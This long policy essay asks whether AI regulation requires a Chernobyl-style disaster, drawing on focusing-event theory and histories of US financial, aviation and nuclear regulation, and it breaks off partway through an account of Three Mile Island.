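# Does AI Regulation Need a Chernobyl-Style Disaster? Focusing Events and Crisis-Driven Policy Change

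## The claim that only a disaster will bring AI regulation

Many people who work on artificial intelligence, or worry about it, believe that governments will not regulate it seriously until it causes a visible catastrophe. They usually compare that catastrophe to Chernobyl, the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded in April 1986. The belief rests on a familiar account of how safety laws get passed, in which a ship sinks or a bank fails, the public is horrified, and legislators pass in months what they had refused for years. Political scientists have studied this account for half a century, and it fits some laws much better than others. If it fits AI, people who want rules can do little except draft them and wait, but if it does not, they don't have to wait, and waiting could do great harm.

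### What Russell and Hinton said

The best-known version of the claim in 2026 came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was relaying a remark by an AI executive he did not name. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Russell said that nearly all the heads of the leading AI companies had admitted to an enormous risk to humanity, most of them only in private. One had told him that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. "Because that would get governments to regulate," Russell explained.

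He told the story again on a podcast that Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, wrote up in July. Gardels's article, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes this version at more length. In it, the executive does not expect governments to step in "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He ranked a disaster followed by government action as the "best case" because he thought it better than the likely alternative, not because he wished for it. In that alternative, governments stay out and later there is "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe".

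This is weak evidence because it is one anonymous person's private opinion about politics, relayed by somebody else, and the two accounts of it differ. In the February account, a disaster *would* get governments to regulate, but in the July account it is "the only way" they will intervene effectively.

Russell himself told a technology conference in Singapore in May, "Don't wait for Chernobyl" (Computer Weekly, *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*). He wants governments to put the burden of proof on developers now, as they do in medicine and aviation. He also doubts that a disaster would lead only to regulation, since people would say "shut it down" and the trillions invested would be wasted. An article in Just Security argued in 2025, from a more industry-friendly position, that light oversight now would help avert such a backlash. Reporters have tended to confuse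 Russell's view with his source's. NDTV attributed to Russell the view that only a disaster could jolt world leaders, and Gardels ended by hoping that "Russell is wrong that only a disaster can save us".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, said in November 2025 that humanity may need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the danger of AI, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). A year later he predicted when it would happen, telling the Guardian: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He added that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton was imagining an AI-powered attack on an energy system, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The attack would cause "a massive brownout" and take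 down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. Hinton thought the world could recover and its leaders would "sit up and take notice".

In that forecast, Hinton predicted attention, which falls well short of law, and only from "world leaders other than Trump". The exception matters because most of the leading AI companies are American. Hinton also does not recommend waiting. In October he had criticised the president's opposition to government safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026). Later in November, he complained to Channel 4 News that "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to live alongside a superintelligent AI. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow the technology down.

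### What counts as regulation, and what counts as a disaster

Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what counts as regulation. A useful definition is binding rules that an agency or a court can enforce by punishing companies that break them. This excludes hearings, bills that have not passed, and voluntary pledges that companies can drop. It also excludes executive orders, in which a US president directs federal agencies, until an agency turns them into rules it can enforce. A definition that included hearings and bills would make nearly every disaster appear to bring regulation, because officials respond to almost any disaster in some way.

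Political scientists call this kind of disaster a "focusing event," a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda. The agenda is the list of problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1997, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) restate his version in *During Disaster*. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that it could be harmed, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland calls such an event a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will change the agenda.

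The definition excludes some enormous catastrophes. COVID-19 had killed more than two million people when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, and it had profoundly affected the agenda of the US Congress. They still concluded that it did not fit the definition, because it unfolded over months, struck everywhere and did not surprise experts. Harm from AI that built up in the same way, for instance through job losses, would not fit either. Officials would learn of it mainly through indicators, which are statistics that reveal a problem gradually.

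A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. A disaster can open one, but so can a worsening indicator, such as a rising unemployment rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy to stress the importance of "early policy windows", and applies the lesson to AI even though no AI disaster had occurred.

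The other two terms are used more in safety debates. A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a much larger future danger believable. A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but did little or no harm. If an AI agent broke into the controls of a power grid and changed nothing, that would be a near miss. It would also be a warning shot if enough people took it as evidence of worse to come. They might not, since some officials could see it as a software bug that had already been fixed.

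### Three claims in one

"We need a Chernobyl before we get regulation" can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

*Necessity* is the claim that there will be no regulation without a disaster. The executive holds this view in Russell's July account. One major law that was binding, enforced and not preceded by a disaster would disprove the strict form of the claim. Its defenders can say instead that regulation hardly ever happens without a disaster, but then they need to estimate how often it does.

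*Sufficiency* is the claim that a disaster will bring regulation. It doesn't follow from the claim that regulation requires a disaster. School shootings in the United States are the standard counterexample, because they dominate the political agenda but don't often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the bitterness of the issue. They argue that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other's.

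There is also a theoretical argument against relying on disasters, which is that they may not reduce companies' incentive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers, each deciding whether to deploy a powerful system first. In a simplified version, the leader wins a prize *V* and the follower gets roughly nothing. If a disaster has probability *p* and would cause each developer a loss of *D*, both bear an expected loss of *pD* whoever wins. Leading is then worth *V* − *pD* and following is worth −*pD*, a difference of *V*, which does not depend on *D*. A warning shot may convince both companies that *D* is ten times larger than they had thought without changing the advantage of going first.

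It can even grow if each company believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because a larger *D* then makes it more urgent not to let the rival win. On this argument, fear alone does not slow the race, and a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make companies and regulators change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability for harm. Legislators would still have to pass the law, and whether they would depends on politics, which the payoffs do not capture.

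The most modest claim is *acceleration*, meaning that a disaster brings regulation sooner, or makes it stronger, than it would otherwise have been. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, comes close to this position. He writes that focusing events can help to break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". For example, Congress had been stuck on oil-spill legislation for years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The spill clearly contributed, but it is much harder to say whether Congress would otherwise have passed the act in 1993, in 2003, or never. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the spill was necessary for the act or only accelerated it.

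### Why a list of laws cannot settle the matter

People who defend the claim usually list examples, such as an act that followed a spill or airport checks that followed hijackings. Every example may be accurate and the list may still not support the conclusion, because it includes only cases in which a law passed.

In a hypothetical set of 300 cases, each case is one hazardous industry in one country over ten years. Some cases had a disaster, and in some the legislature passed a major law. Where both happened, the disaster came first.

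| World A (invented numbers) | Major law | No major law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| No disaster | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 280 | 300 |

In World A, 18 of the 20 laws (90 per cent) came after a disaster, but only 18 of the 120 disasters (15 per cent) were followed by a law. The percentages differ because disasters are six times as common as laws. Somebody who looks only at the laws will conclude that disasters drive regulation, but anyone who expects a law after a particular disaster will be wrong about six times in seven.

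Disasters do matter in World A. Without one, the chance of a law is 2 in 180, or about 1 per cent, so a disaster makes a law more than thirteen times as likely. But nobody could have learned that from the list of laws either, as a second world shows.

| World B (invented numbers) | Major law | No major law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 18 | 252 | 270 |
| No disaster | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 280 | 300 |

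The column of laws is identical, so 90 per cent of laws still came after a disaster. But the chance of a law is now 6.7 per cent both with a disaster (18 in 270) and without one (2 in 30). Disasters in World B therefore have no effect on legislation. They precede most laws because they occurred in 270 of the 300 cases.

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by their outcome. In practice the lists are worse than the column in the table, because their compilers tend to forget laws like the two in the table that had no disaster behind them, which have no story attached. Only those entries could refute the claim that a disaster is strictly necessary for a law, and even a complete list of laws can't test anything more than that claim. Testing whether a disaster is sufficient requires starting from the disasters, including the 102 in World A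 that produced no law.

Even comparing cases from all four cells doesn't test whether disasters only speed up laws that would have passed anyway. Suppose a law would have passed in three years, but an accident brings it forward to next spring. It goes in the top left cell, along with any law that would never have passed without an accident.

### There is always an accident to name

World B, with its disasters in nine cases out of ten, is closer than World A to what is normal for a hazardous industry, at least if "disaster" means any accident bad enough to make the news. Suppose such accidents happen at random, once every two years on average, and have no influence on legislation. The chance that at least one falls in the two years before a given law is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or 63 per cent. A historian who looks back five years from the law has a 1 − e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 92 per cent, chance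 of finding one.

Finding a recent incident that preceded a law will be even easier with AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used the monitor's records from January 2018 to October 2024 to project three scenarios. Incidents could exceed 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst scenario and would decline under strong oversight in the best. Unless incidents nearly disappear, any legislature that passes an AI law will be able to cite a recent one in the preamble, whatever legislators' actual reasons for voting for it.

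People also have political reasons to name a disaster as the cause of a law. After an event, policy entrepreneurs, who work to attach a prepared proposal to a problem, argue that their proposal would have prevented the event or made it milder. Their opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the costs of acting become clearer. Birkland argues that large events become symbols in the process, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits it. By the time a law passes, its supporters have been telling the story of its origin for months, and later writers find that story in the archive. The law may not have resulted from one decisive accident. O'Donovan's 2017 research, which DeLeo and colleagues review, found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates.

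Birkland concedes that his own theory has a related weakness, because nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects appear. In his work, he has looked for those effects over the following two years. This is tolerable as long as researchers decide in advance which events count and how long to watch, and then report the events after which nothing happened. When a law did follow a disaster, they also have to find out what legislators had already drafted by the day before the disaster, and how close it was to passing.

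## Crashes that created financial and aviation regulators, 1907 to 1958

American banks, stock exchanges and airlines are standard examples of regulation prompted by disaster. Congress did create or rebuild their federal regulators after famous crashes, but it acted more slowly than the usual story suggests.

| Event | Law | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| Banking panic, October 1907 | Federal Reserve Act, 23 December 1913 | 74 |
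| Stock market crash, October 1929 | Securities Act, 27 May 1933 | 43 |
| The same crash | Securities Exchange Act, 6 June 1934 | 55 |
| No single event | Air Commerce Act, 20 May 1926 | none |
| Airliner crash in Missouri, 6 May 1935 | Civil Aeronautics Act, 23 June 1938 | 38 |
| Collision over the Grand Canyon, 30 June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, 23 August 1958 | 26 |

A researcher who followed each event for two years, as Birkland has done, would miss every law in the table, though the last by only eight weeks. Congress acted sooner in two cases, but it created only temporary bodies: a study commission seven months after the panic of 1907, and a technical board thirteen months after the Grand Canyon collision. Most of what decided the final laws happened between the events and the laws' passage.

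### The Panic of 1907

In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York trust companies, which were lightly supervised rivals of the banks. The United States had no central bank to lend to them, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised a rescue with the Treasury and other bankers. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the economy shrank by more than 10 per cent in the recession of 1907–08. That is about twice the fall in the recession a century later. According to the blog, this panic "and the many before it" convinced Congress that a lasting solution was needed.

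The earlier panics had already produced a reform movement, whose history George Selgin traces in a study for the Cato Institute. In May 1908 Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which set up a National Monetary Commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich, a Republican. Aldrich took experts to the European capitals, where they were "stunned" by how much more efficient the banking systems seemed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *United States. National Monetary Commission*. He came back with a plan for a National Reserve Association. Selgin regards the commission as a façade for Aldrich's own agenda, which leading New York bankers had shaped.

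Supporters of the plan had distributed more than a million pieces of literature, but two parties condemned it in their 1912 platforms, and the Democrats, who won the election, specifically opposed a central bank. They still put many of the plan's best features into their own bill, according to an early textbook account, *Plan Of National Monetary Commission*. The House received that bill on 26 June 1913, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it on 23 December. It required nationally chartered banks to join a system of regional reserve banks and keep reserves with them, under a supervising board in Washington.

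The panic of 1907 put banking reform on the agenda and led Congress to commission research on it. A later publicity campaign helped keep reform on the agenda through the presidential election of 1912, and Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913 without a new panic to force the vote. Selgin argues that the campaign was effective enough to compel the Democrats to offer a plan similar to the one developed from that research. If so, the main result of the 1907 panic was a detailed proposal that survived its sponsors' defeat.

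### Why the crash of 1929 took so long to produce a law

Share prices collapsed in the last week of October 1929, and by November the market had lost some $26 billion in value. President Herbert Hoover asked banks to enforce their own internal rules. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)* recounts that he did not ask the Senate to investigate until 1932, prompted by rumours about "bear raiders", speculators who drive prices down for profit. The inquiry began as an attempt to prop up the market and led to federal securities law.

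The Senate committee's investigation made little progress for eleven months. Bank executives refused to hand over records, and witnesses dodged questions. Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, told the senators that "The Exchange is a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel. Pecora subpoenaed the banks' internal documents, read thousands of them with his staff, and summoned the most famous bankers first because they would attract the most press.

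Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, testified on 21 February (SEC Historical Society archive). He acknowledged that he had an income of more than $1.2 million in 1929 and had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. He also admitted that the bank had raised $50 million in stock and, without telling investors, had moved the money to an affiliate to cover bad loans to the Cuban sugar industry. Days later, an investor named Edgar Brown described how the bank's brokers had persuaded him to swap $225,000 in government bonds for shares, then shamed him when he wanted to sell. Mitchell resigned soon after testifying.

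The crash had not supplied this information, because a fall in prices doesn't prove that anybody wronged the investors who lost money. Pecora identified people to blame for the losses. A US Capitol exhibition, *The Stock Market Crash*, notes that the practices he exposed were mostly legal, though people judged them unethical. That probably strengthened the case for legislation, since nobody could argue that enforcing the existing law would be enough.

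The change of government is harder to weigh because Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, only eleven days after Mitchell's testimony. The committee had hired Pecora while Peter Norbeck, a Republican, was still its chairman, so the new government didn't initiate the hearings. But Roosevelt signed a federal securities law within three months of taking office, after Hoover had signed none in the forty months following the crash. Duncan Fletcher, the Democrat who succeeded Norbeck, also widened the inquiry to cover private banks. John Kingdon's later theory treats a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics as separate streams, and the United States had all three in the spring of 1933.

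By then the disaster had spread beyond the stock market. Thousands of banks had closed, and nearly a quarter of Americans were out of work. Much of the pressure on Congress came from this slow collapse, which doesn't fit the definition of a focusing event well. Congress would have faced some form of that pressure even if share prices had fallen gradually.

The proposals weren't new either. Kansas had required sellers of securities to get a state official's approval since 1911, and most states had followed with their own laws. The Securities Act of 1933 instead required companies offering new securities to the public to register them with a federal agency and disclose their finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regulation to trading in existing shares. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required stock exchanges to register with the agency and listed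 companies to file regular reports. Between the two acts, Congress passed the Banking Act of June 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking and insured deposits.

The Senate Historical Office describes opposition to the 1934 act as weak, but Fletcher was less sure. A month before Roosevelt signed the act, he told the Senate that financial lobbyists were "not powerful enough to defy Congress", and added, "At least that is my hope."

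### Banner's three centuries of market falls

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Stuart Banner reviewed England and the United States since the late seventeenth century and concluded that the cause was crashes. Most major new securities rules came right after a fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American rules in 1792, after a crash that year. No burst of regulation followed when speculators adopted new technology, whether faster stagecoaches, the telegraph or the telephone.

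Banner argues that the public has always suspected speculators of manipulating prices, corrupting politics and producing nothing. While prices rise, too many people are making money for that suspicion to lead to regulation. A crash removes much of the opposition, and a majority then supports complaints that are generations old. This mechanism differs from public shock at a newly revealed danger, and it would not automatically apply to an industry whose accidents hurt bystanders and leave its investors rich.

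Banner's evidence is stronger than a list of laws because he also dates the price falls. He lists six for eighteenth-century England: 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all but the 1758–62 fall. Prices were falling in only about a third of the years from 1720 to 1773, so the match is unlikely to be chance. However, some of the bills Parliament considered failed. Banner calls the pattern "a general trend, not an absolute rule", with some crashes leading to no regulation and some regulation following no crash. He also counts the acts of the 1930s as coming "soon after" 1929, which is a generous description of a gap of three and a half years.

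A later statistical analysis of 200 years of corporate scandals, described by its researchers on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website, found that scandals do tend to come before regulation. But the researchers found no evidence that the rules effectively curbed later misconduct, and more regulation predicted more fraud. They suggest that companies moved their activities to areas the new rules did not reach.

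### The aviation law that the industry asked for

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress did not act, according to ATC History's *FAA History*. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which adopted most of what Wilson had wanted and required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, set up airways and investigate accidents. These binding rules are the best evidence in this period against the view that regulation always needs a catastrophe.

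Industry leaders had urged the government to adopt the law because they believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without it, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012). Unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots were common, and passengers had little reason to trust either. The industry also had money at stake, because in 1925 Congress had allowed the Post Office to pay private airlines to carry mail, which offered struggling companies a steady income. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, opponents of the law distrusted federal interference or thought the states should regulate aviation.

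President Calvin Coolidge settled the argument by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow and backing its recommendations. A congressional inquiry reached mostly similar conclusions, and Coolidge signed the act on 20 May 1926.

A military accident and the scandal that followed help to explain when the Morrow board met. Coolidge appointed the board in September 1925, days after the navy airship Shenandoah broke up over Ohio, killing 14 people, and Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the army and navy of incompetence. But the scandal concerned military aviation, and licensing civilian pilots would not have saved the airship. Airlines wanted inspectors because they expected safety rules to bring them customers, not because of the scandal.

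### The death of Senator Cutting

At about 3:30 a.m. on 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner flying from Los Angeles to Newark crashed near Atlanta, Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico and several others. The Bureau of Air Commerce's *Report of the Accident Board* (1935) names five people killed and eight seriously injured, so the FAA's later chronology must be wrong to say that eight people were aboard.

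The bureau was investigating an accident in a system it ran. It blamed the Weather Bureau's forecast and misjudgements by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. In June 1936, a Senate committee under Royal Copeland issued a report that blamed faulty navigation aids and criticised the bureau more broadly. According to the chronology entry, which Aireform reproduces, this dispute gave "impetus" to the 1938 law. Time magazine reported that an investigator testified at the committee's hearings that the bureau had economised "to a hazardous extent".

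Yet the law's central idea was older than the crash. Congress had created a Federal Aviation Commission in 1934, and in January 1935 the commission called for an independent authority to regulate the airlines. An encyclopedia entry, *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, presents the act as a response to that recommendation. The proposal stalled for three years, even after five major crashes in December 1936 and January 1937, which Time's *Transport* called "the grimmest two months in U. S. flying history". The obstacle was bureaucratic, since the Post Office and the Commerce Department each stood to lose power over aviation, as Time's *Transport* (1938) reported. Two rival bills also differed over how much of that power the president should gain.

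In 1938 the Roosevelt administration argued that control of aviation belonged near the president because aviation mattered to national defence. Both bills passed, and a joint committee merged them, keeping most of what the administration wanted. Beyond safety, the law let the new Civil Aeronautics Authority regulate fares and routes. *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation* (Navasarkian, 2022) calls this the country's first comprehensive regime for commercial airlines. According to Kreindler's *Civil Aeronautics Act*, a separate three-member Air Safety Board would investigate accidents, so the agency that managed the airways no longer judged its own part in a crash. The board directly addressed the quarrel over Senator Cutting's death, but the power over fares did not, and Congress would probably have thought of that power without the crash.

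### The Grand Canyon, year by year

The Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration, has the clearest disaster story. Ronan (2026), in *America 250*, recounts that two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, shocking the nation, and that Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act two years later. This account is accurate but leaves out what the government was doing before the collision and the two further collisions that came just before the vote.

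In 1948, before the collision, a technical commission recommended that the government modernise the airways and merge civilian and military air traffic control. The Truman administration adopted the plan in 1949, but the Korean War and budget cuts slowed it. By 1955 the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran air traffic control, had no more staff than in 1947, although airline traffic had doubled since 1949. Controllers relied on positions that pilots reported by radio and could not locate an aircraft to within five miles, according to *FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983).

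There had been plenty of warnings. The FAA's official chronology (2022) lists 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and another agency history, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, lists 80. Most involved small planes and attracted little notice. But in 1949 an Eastern Air Lines DC-4 had collided with a fighter plane at Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington, killing all 55 people on the airliner, including George Bates, a serving congressman from Massachusetts. Congress created no new agency, and the CAA's appropriations fell in the early 1950s, so a study that works backward from new laws would miss this crash.

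Historians disagree about what prompted the White House to act. Milner credits a collision near Cincinnati in January 1955, which killed 15 people. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, which draws on archive papers, starts with a letter from the same month, in which Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential adviser, complained that nobody had taken "a really good look" at the future of air transport. After a study group reported that the airspace was already overcrowded, President Dwight Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, on 10 February 1956 to draw up a plan. A House subcommittee opened hearings on the federal role in aviation on 25 June, five days before the Grand Canyon collision.

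On the morning of 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at about 21,000 feet, killing all 128 people on the two planes. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes would reach the same line at the same altitude at 10:31. The controller did not warn the crews, and the rules did not require a warning in uncontrolled airspace. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents, concluded that the pilots "did not see each other in time".

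Less than a week after searchers recovered the last body, the CAA's head went before the Senate Appropriations Committee and secured enough money for 82 long-range radars and hundreds of radio beacons. The agency's budget for airway facilities rose from $16 million in the fiscal year that ended on the day of the collision to $75 million in the next. This funding was the collision's most direct effect. It paid for equipment that experts had been requesting since 1948, and it required no new law. In August, the civilian and military authorities also agreed on a shared navigation system after a long stalemate.

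In April 1957, Curtis submitted an interim report before finishing the full study, so that Congress could act that year. He proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop and choose equipment for both civilian and military traffic. Eisenhower signed the act creating it on 14 August, almost word for word as Curtis had drafted it. One of the FAA's histories says that Eisenhower did so "as a result of the collision". That overstates the collision's role, because Curtis had already been at work for nearly five months when it happened, though it probably explains the hurry.

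In his final report in May, Curtis recommended a permanent and independent Federal Aviation Agency. In the August act, Congress asked for a proposal for one by 15 January 1959, and the airlines' trade association endorsed the idea in November. At the end of 1957, jet airliners were due within a year, but the government lacked the basic rule that might have prevented the accident. Pilots could still choose to fly by sight in good weather, even in the new high-altitude zone that the CAA set up in December.

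On 21 April 1958, an Air Force fighter on a training flight hit a United DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. Time's *AIR AGE* reported that civilian controllers did not know the jet was there. Investigators partly blamed the air base and the CAA for failing to reduce "a known collision exposure", according to the official finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. On 20 May, a military trainer struck a Capital Airlines Viscount over Brunswick, Maryland, killing 12 people.

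Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the next day, and a day later it had 33 co-sponsors. Without waiting for the bill to pass, the Civil Aeronautics Board used its existing powers on 28 May to let the CAA ban visual flight on chosen high-altitude routes in all weather. The first five such routes opened in June. The ban covered only a few routes, but it was the change most obviously needed after the Grand Canyon collision, and it came only after almost two years and two more collisions.

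On 13 June, in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending the Establishment of a Federal Aviation Agency*, President Eisenhower (1958) wrote that he had intended to send his proposal early in the next session, but that the Maryland collision had made the need "so urgent" that Congress should act at once. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and he signed it on 23 August.

Monroney's bill took 94 days to become law. If Eisenhower had submitted a proposal on 15 January 1959 and Congress had handled it at the same pace, he would have signed it in mid-April. By this rough estimate, the collisions of 1958 brought the act forward by about eight months. The true figure may be larger, because Congress was hurrying, and without the deaths the armed forces might have fought harder to keep control of their airspace. The comment *Air Law*, in the Michigan Law Review, goes further and argues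 that it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress to the need for immediate action. Congress had asked for the proposal nine months earlier, so it already saw a need for action, if not for immediate action.

The deaths affected when the act passed much more than what it contained. As Curtis had recommended, the act put civilian and military use of the airspace under one administrator, who also took over writing safety rules. Congress departed from his plan by leaving accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

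In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing more than 130 people. The new agency soon banned civil aircraft from exceeding 250 knots at low altitude near their destination and required pilots flying on instruments to report failed navigation or radio equipment, according to an FAA history. The agency already had the power to write these rules, so Congress did not need to pass a law.

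## Nuclear power: licensing before the accidents, and what the accidents changed, 1946 to 2015

Governments were regulating nuclear power decades before Chernobyl. In 1954, when no American company had a power reactor, the US Congress made it illegal to run a private reactor without a federal licence. This was 25 years before the accident at Three Mile Island and 32 years before Chernobyl. Those accidents, and the one at Fukushima in 2011, changed nuclear rules by very different amounts, and most of the changes were additions to the existing system.

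### Four laws without a reactor accident

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. Congress wanted secrecy and more bombs as the Cold War began, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). The act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing.

By 1954 the same rivalry was pushing Congress the other way. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to build a civil nuclear industry, and that energy-poor countries would then align with Moscow. They also wanted to show that atomic energy had uses besides weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore opened the technology to private companies and required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. To build a plant, a utility needed a construction permit, which the AEC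 granted if it accepted the safety analysis. Once the plant was complete, the utility needed a licence to load fuel and start the reactor.

As with the airlines in 1926, safety rules for nuclear power came as part of an effort to start the industry. Its promoters feared excessive regulation, but they also knew that one bad accident could set them back years. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that accidents might happen "no matter how careful" anyone tried to be.

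That fear led to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but this still looked too small for a serious accident. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress helped. The act added $500 million of government cover per reactor, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson had picked rather arbitrarily to avoid giving the industry unlimited cover. Congress legislated for a catastrophe that had not happened, mainly because companies would not invest otherwise.

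Anderson attached safety reforms to the bill after a scandal over a safety report the AEC had withheld. In 1956 the AEC's outside safety advisers had warned that they lacked the information to say whether an experimental reactor, planned within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, could run without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the warning to Michigan's governor, offered it to Congress only in confidence, and approved construction by three votes to one. Anderson's amendments required the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold public hearings on every reactor. The agency disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance. In 1966 some of the fuel in that reactor melted, releasing very little radioactivity, and Congress did not change the law.

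The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had complained for years that an agency promoting reactors could not police them. President Richard Nixon backed the change because, after the Arab oil embargo, he wanted an agency that would license plants faster.

The AEC had also tightened its rules several times without an accident. In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling after a leak, using an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, but in June 1971 it imposed new cooling criteria that could force plants to run at lower temperatures. That month it also proposed design targets that would cut permitted radioactive releases about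 a hundredfold, partly in response to the scientists John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin. They had calculated that the existing limits could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everybody received the maximum dose, an estimate most radiation specialists thought far too high. Thomas Birkland later found that accidents did not drive congressional hearings on nuclear power either.

Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC treated the growth of the industry as the more immediate need. This criticism is more credible because they were the NRC's own historians, who might be expected to favor the regulators. The United States had binding nuclear regulation before an accident, but its regulator was often reluctant to use it.

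Britain is a weaker example of licensing before an accident. Parliament introduced licences for private reactors in 1959, two years after a fire at Windscale, a military plutonium works, spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland.

### Was Hiroshima the disaster?

Someone who thinks regulation requires a disaster can point to the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which happened before there was a nuclear power industry. The American bombs killed more than 100,000 people in August 1945. Legislators then needed no persuading that the technology was dangerous, and Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act within a year.

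This is a good explanation of the 1946 act, which went beyond regulation and shut out private industry, but a weaker one of the safety rules. The United States had dropped the bombs on purpose and wanted to make more, and the rules for reactors came eight years after the act, while Congress was loosening its control. The hazards were also different. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and the AEC's engineers worried about matters such as how the steel inside a reactor would hold up under stress.

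Nuclear weapons affected the later rules gradually, as evidence accumulated. Fallout from bomb tests in the 1950s made the public anxious about small doses of radiation. Scientific bodies lowered their recommended limits, and the AEC's matching rules took effect in January 1961.

The atomic bombs probably mattered most because they led to a system in which companies needed the government's permission to use nuclear technology. The US government owned the technology first and let companies in on conditions, so in 1954 no established reactor business stood to lose its freedom, as AI companies do now. If Hiroshima counts as the necessary disaster, then AI regulation would not need a Chernobyl-style accident, because a deliberate attack with a related technology would be enough.

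### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping as steam, and they had no gauge for the water level around the core. They feared that the system was getting too full, so they cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

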